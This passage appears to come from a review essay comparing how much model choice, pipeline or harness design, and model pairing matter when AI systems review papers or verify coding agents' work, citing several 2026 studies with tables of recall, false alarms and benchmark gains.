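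Precision was much worse in 2025. The survey *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites SPOT, a benchmark of 91 errors that authors confirmed in their own published papers. For every model tested, at most 6.1% of the errors it reported matched confirmed ones.

### How instructions change the gap between models

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful data on both recall and false alarms. The researchers inserted errors into 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. Each copy had only four errors, which put short reviews at less of a disadvantage. Three models reviewed the papers with two different prompts, a one-sentence request for a referee report and 978 lines of instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 also used both prompts in Claude Code, where it could run programs and download papers. The table shows the percentage of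 errors found.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 61.3 | 63.9 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 | 53.3 | 43.9 | 72.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 28.8 | 61.0 | 34.4 | 73.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 37.3 | 11.1 | 51.1 |

With the short prompt, the gap between the best and worst single-call model was 49 points in astrophysics and 53 in machine learning. The long prompt reduced it to 24 and 30 points, but its effect depended heavily on the model. On the astrophysics papers, it raised Gemini's score by 25 points and GPT-5.5's by less than one, apparently because GPT-5.5 already did most of what the long prompt asked.

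Tools helped only when the prompt led the model to use them. With the short prompt, Claude found fewer errors in Claude Code than in a single call, because it just read the paper and replied. With the long prompt on astrophysics papers, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts and found 8 points more than a single call did.

Even then, it never downloaded a cited paper. Skepthical, a system that Zubeldia and colleagues built from three companies' models, always downloads cited papers. On the astrophysics papers, it found 47% of the citation errors, while no other system found more than 27%. Downloading gave it no advantage on the machine-learning papers, probably because the models' training had already covered that literature well.

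Skepthical had the highest overall recall in astrophysics, at 70.6%, and a recall of 76.7% in machine learning. But a single GPT-5.5 call reached 68.9% and 76.1% when given a shorter version of the detailed instructions. At least by this measure, a strong model with a good prompt did almost as well as the whole multi-agent system.

To measure false alarms, the researchers also had each system review clean copies. Most systems were clearly wrong in fewer than 10% of their objections, and Skepthical was clearly wrong in 3% to 4%. With the long prompt, the three single-call models were wrong in 12% to 23% of their objections to the machine-learning papers. These figures leave out vague or debatable comments, so the share of objections an author finds unhelpful could be higher.

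A false-alarm rate can also rise even when a reviewer raises fewer false objections. On the machine-learning papers, the long prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false objections from 12 to 9. But it cut total objections from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from 9% to 13%.

### Seven coding agents and seventeen checks

The harness study by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues has the largest grid of this kind. It used the same verifier for every independent review, so it tests which agents benefit from being checked but not how well different models check.

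The averages below are a new calculation from the paper's tables. They show how many percentage points each model gained across the 17 designs, and which type of check helped it most.

| Agent | Average gain, Terminal-Bench | Best check, Terminal-Bench | Average gain, SWE-bench Verified | Best check, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 10.3 | Review (+19.0) | 0.3 | Three-way tie (+4.6) |
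| Qwen3.8-Max | 10.0 | Three-way tie (+13.3) | 0.8 | Review (+5.7) |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.3 | Review (+9.5) | 3.3 | Completion gate (+13.8) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 6.8 | Completion gate (+17.9) | 1.2 | Review (+6.9) |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 1.1 | Review (+7.1) | 2.6 | Completion gate (+10.3) |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | −1.3 | Review (+8.3) | 3.6 | Review (+20.7) |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 3.1 | Review (+11.9) | 9.5 | Reminder (+14.9) |

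How much a check helped depended slightly more on the model than on the pipeline design. On Terminal-Bench, the average gain varied by 11.6 points across models and 8.8 points across designs. On SWE-bench Verified, it varied by 9.2 points across models and 7.7 points across designs.

The best design also differed from model to model. On each benchmark, the design with the highest average was best for only one of the seven models, and on SWE-bench Verified it only tied for best for that model. No model had the same best design on both benchmarks.

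Much of this apparently strong evidence for careful pairing is probably due to chance. The model and the design together leave 34% of the variation unexplained on Terminal-Bench and 53% on SWE-bench Verified. These unexplained differences are typically about 4 to 5 points. Each score rests on fewer than 100 runs, and if every run had an even chance of success, luck alone would move a score by about 5 points. Luck also affects the comparison between models, because all 17 gains for a model are measured from the same baseline. An unusually low baseline score would make every check look good for that model.

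Kimi-K2.7-Code is a more convincing case. Its large gains from independent review on SWE-bench Verified averaged 17 points, while the other 13 designs lowered its score by an average of 0.5 points. On Terminal-Bench, review raised its score by an average of 4 points and the other designs lowered it by 3. This pattern is unlikely to be luck, since it appears across so many designs and on both benchmarks. Kimi seems to benefit when another model finds its errors, but not when the harness prompts it to find them itself.

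### The case for the model

The best evidence that the model matters more comes from coding agents. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 65 tasks to make software faster. GLM beat DeepSeek by 12.7 points averaged over harnesses (p = 0.001), while the best harness led the others by only about 3 points averaged over models, which wasn't statistically significant.

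*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Pairs of agents that used the same model in different harnesses had the same outcome, success or failure, on 85% to 93% of tasks, compared with 47% to 88% for pairs that used different models in the same harness. The paper also argues that the harness matters less with each generation of models. Part of that trend follows automatically from higher solve rates, because two agents that each solve 90% of the tasks must have the same outcome on at least 80% of them.

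Both studies are about solving. A generally stronger model isn't always a better reviewer. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of models for code review, Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently beat the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### The case for the pipeline

A pipeline can greatly improve a model's results without changing the model, as the olympiad pipeline did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it also used far more computation.

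*ISO-Bench* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two harnesses, Claude Code and TRAE, on tasks to speed up the software that runs language models. In one codebase, Claude Code succeeded on 46% of the tasks and TRAE on 28%. In the other, Claude Code succeeded on 27% and TRAE on 80%. These gaps are larger than most differences between leading models, but neither harness did better in both codebases.

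Harnesses also influence how agents fail. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. Each harness had a typical failure that appeared with both models. In one harness, agents tended to idle until they ran out of time. A better model might not remove such failures.

### The case for the pairing

A third possibility is that the assignment of models to jobs matters most. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, tested this with a benchmark suite called AgentCARD. They tried all 16 ways of assigning four models to two roles, writing a plan and carrying it out. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Lite software tasks that each assignment solved.

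| Planner | GPT-5.4 executes | Claude Opus 4.6 executes | MiniMax-M2.7 executes | GLM-5.1 executes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 71.6 | 76.2 | 44.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7 | 66.4 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 48.1 | 49.1 | 20.2 | 52.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 60.0 | 65.8 | 54.7 | 68.0 |

MiniMax-M2.7 was the best executor of GPT-5.4's plans but by far the worst executor of its own. By the same calculation as before, the choice of planner explains 38% of the variation in this table, the choice of executor 12%, and the interaction between the two 50%. The reported margins of error are 2 to 3 points, so this interaction is much too large to be chance.

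But the paper's headline gain of 44 points for the best pair is misleading. It compares the pair with a mixture of the two models' single-model teams at the same cost, which in this case was close to MiniMax working alone. The best single-model team, GPT-5.4 in both roles, solved 68.2%, only 8 points less than the pair.

Jiang and colleagues also measured whether a better model helps more as planner or as executor. They tested all four combinations of a weak and a strong model in the two roles, then averaged the effect of upgrading each role with the other weak and with the other strong. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company reports, replacing Qwen3.5-4B with Qwen3.5-27B as executor raised accuracy by 31.3 points with the weak planner and 37.3 with the strong one, an average of 34.3. The same upgrade for the planner lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. On a medical benchmark, upgrading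 the planner added 29 points and upgrading the executor only 3.

In a smaller experiment, a third model checked the plan before MiniMax-M2.7 carried it out. The tasks came from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use.

| Planner | No verifier | GLM-5.1 verifies | GPT-5.4 verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 69.9% | 74.5% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | 75.3% | 80.4% |

Without a verifier, accuracy was 10.5 points higher with GPT-5.4's plans than with GLM-5.1's. With GPT-5.4 as verifier, GLM-5.1's plans did slightly better. As verifier, GLM-5.1 improved its own plans but made GPT-5.4's worse. Swapping which model planned and which verified changed accuracy by 8.5 points, with the pipeline unchanged.

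This is the most direct evidence that choosing a solver and choosing a verifier are separate decisions, but it comes from only one small experiment. The verifier checked a plan rather than a finished answer. The best team beat the best team without a verifier by 3.4 points, not much more than the margin of error. GPT-5.4 was also the better planner of the two, so some of its value as a verifier may have come from re-solving the task.
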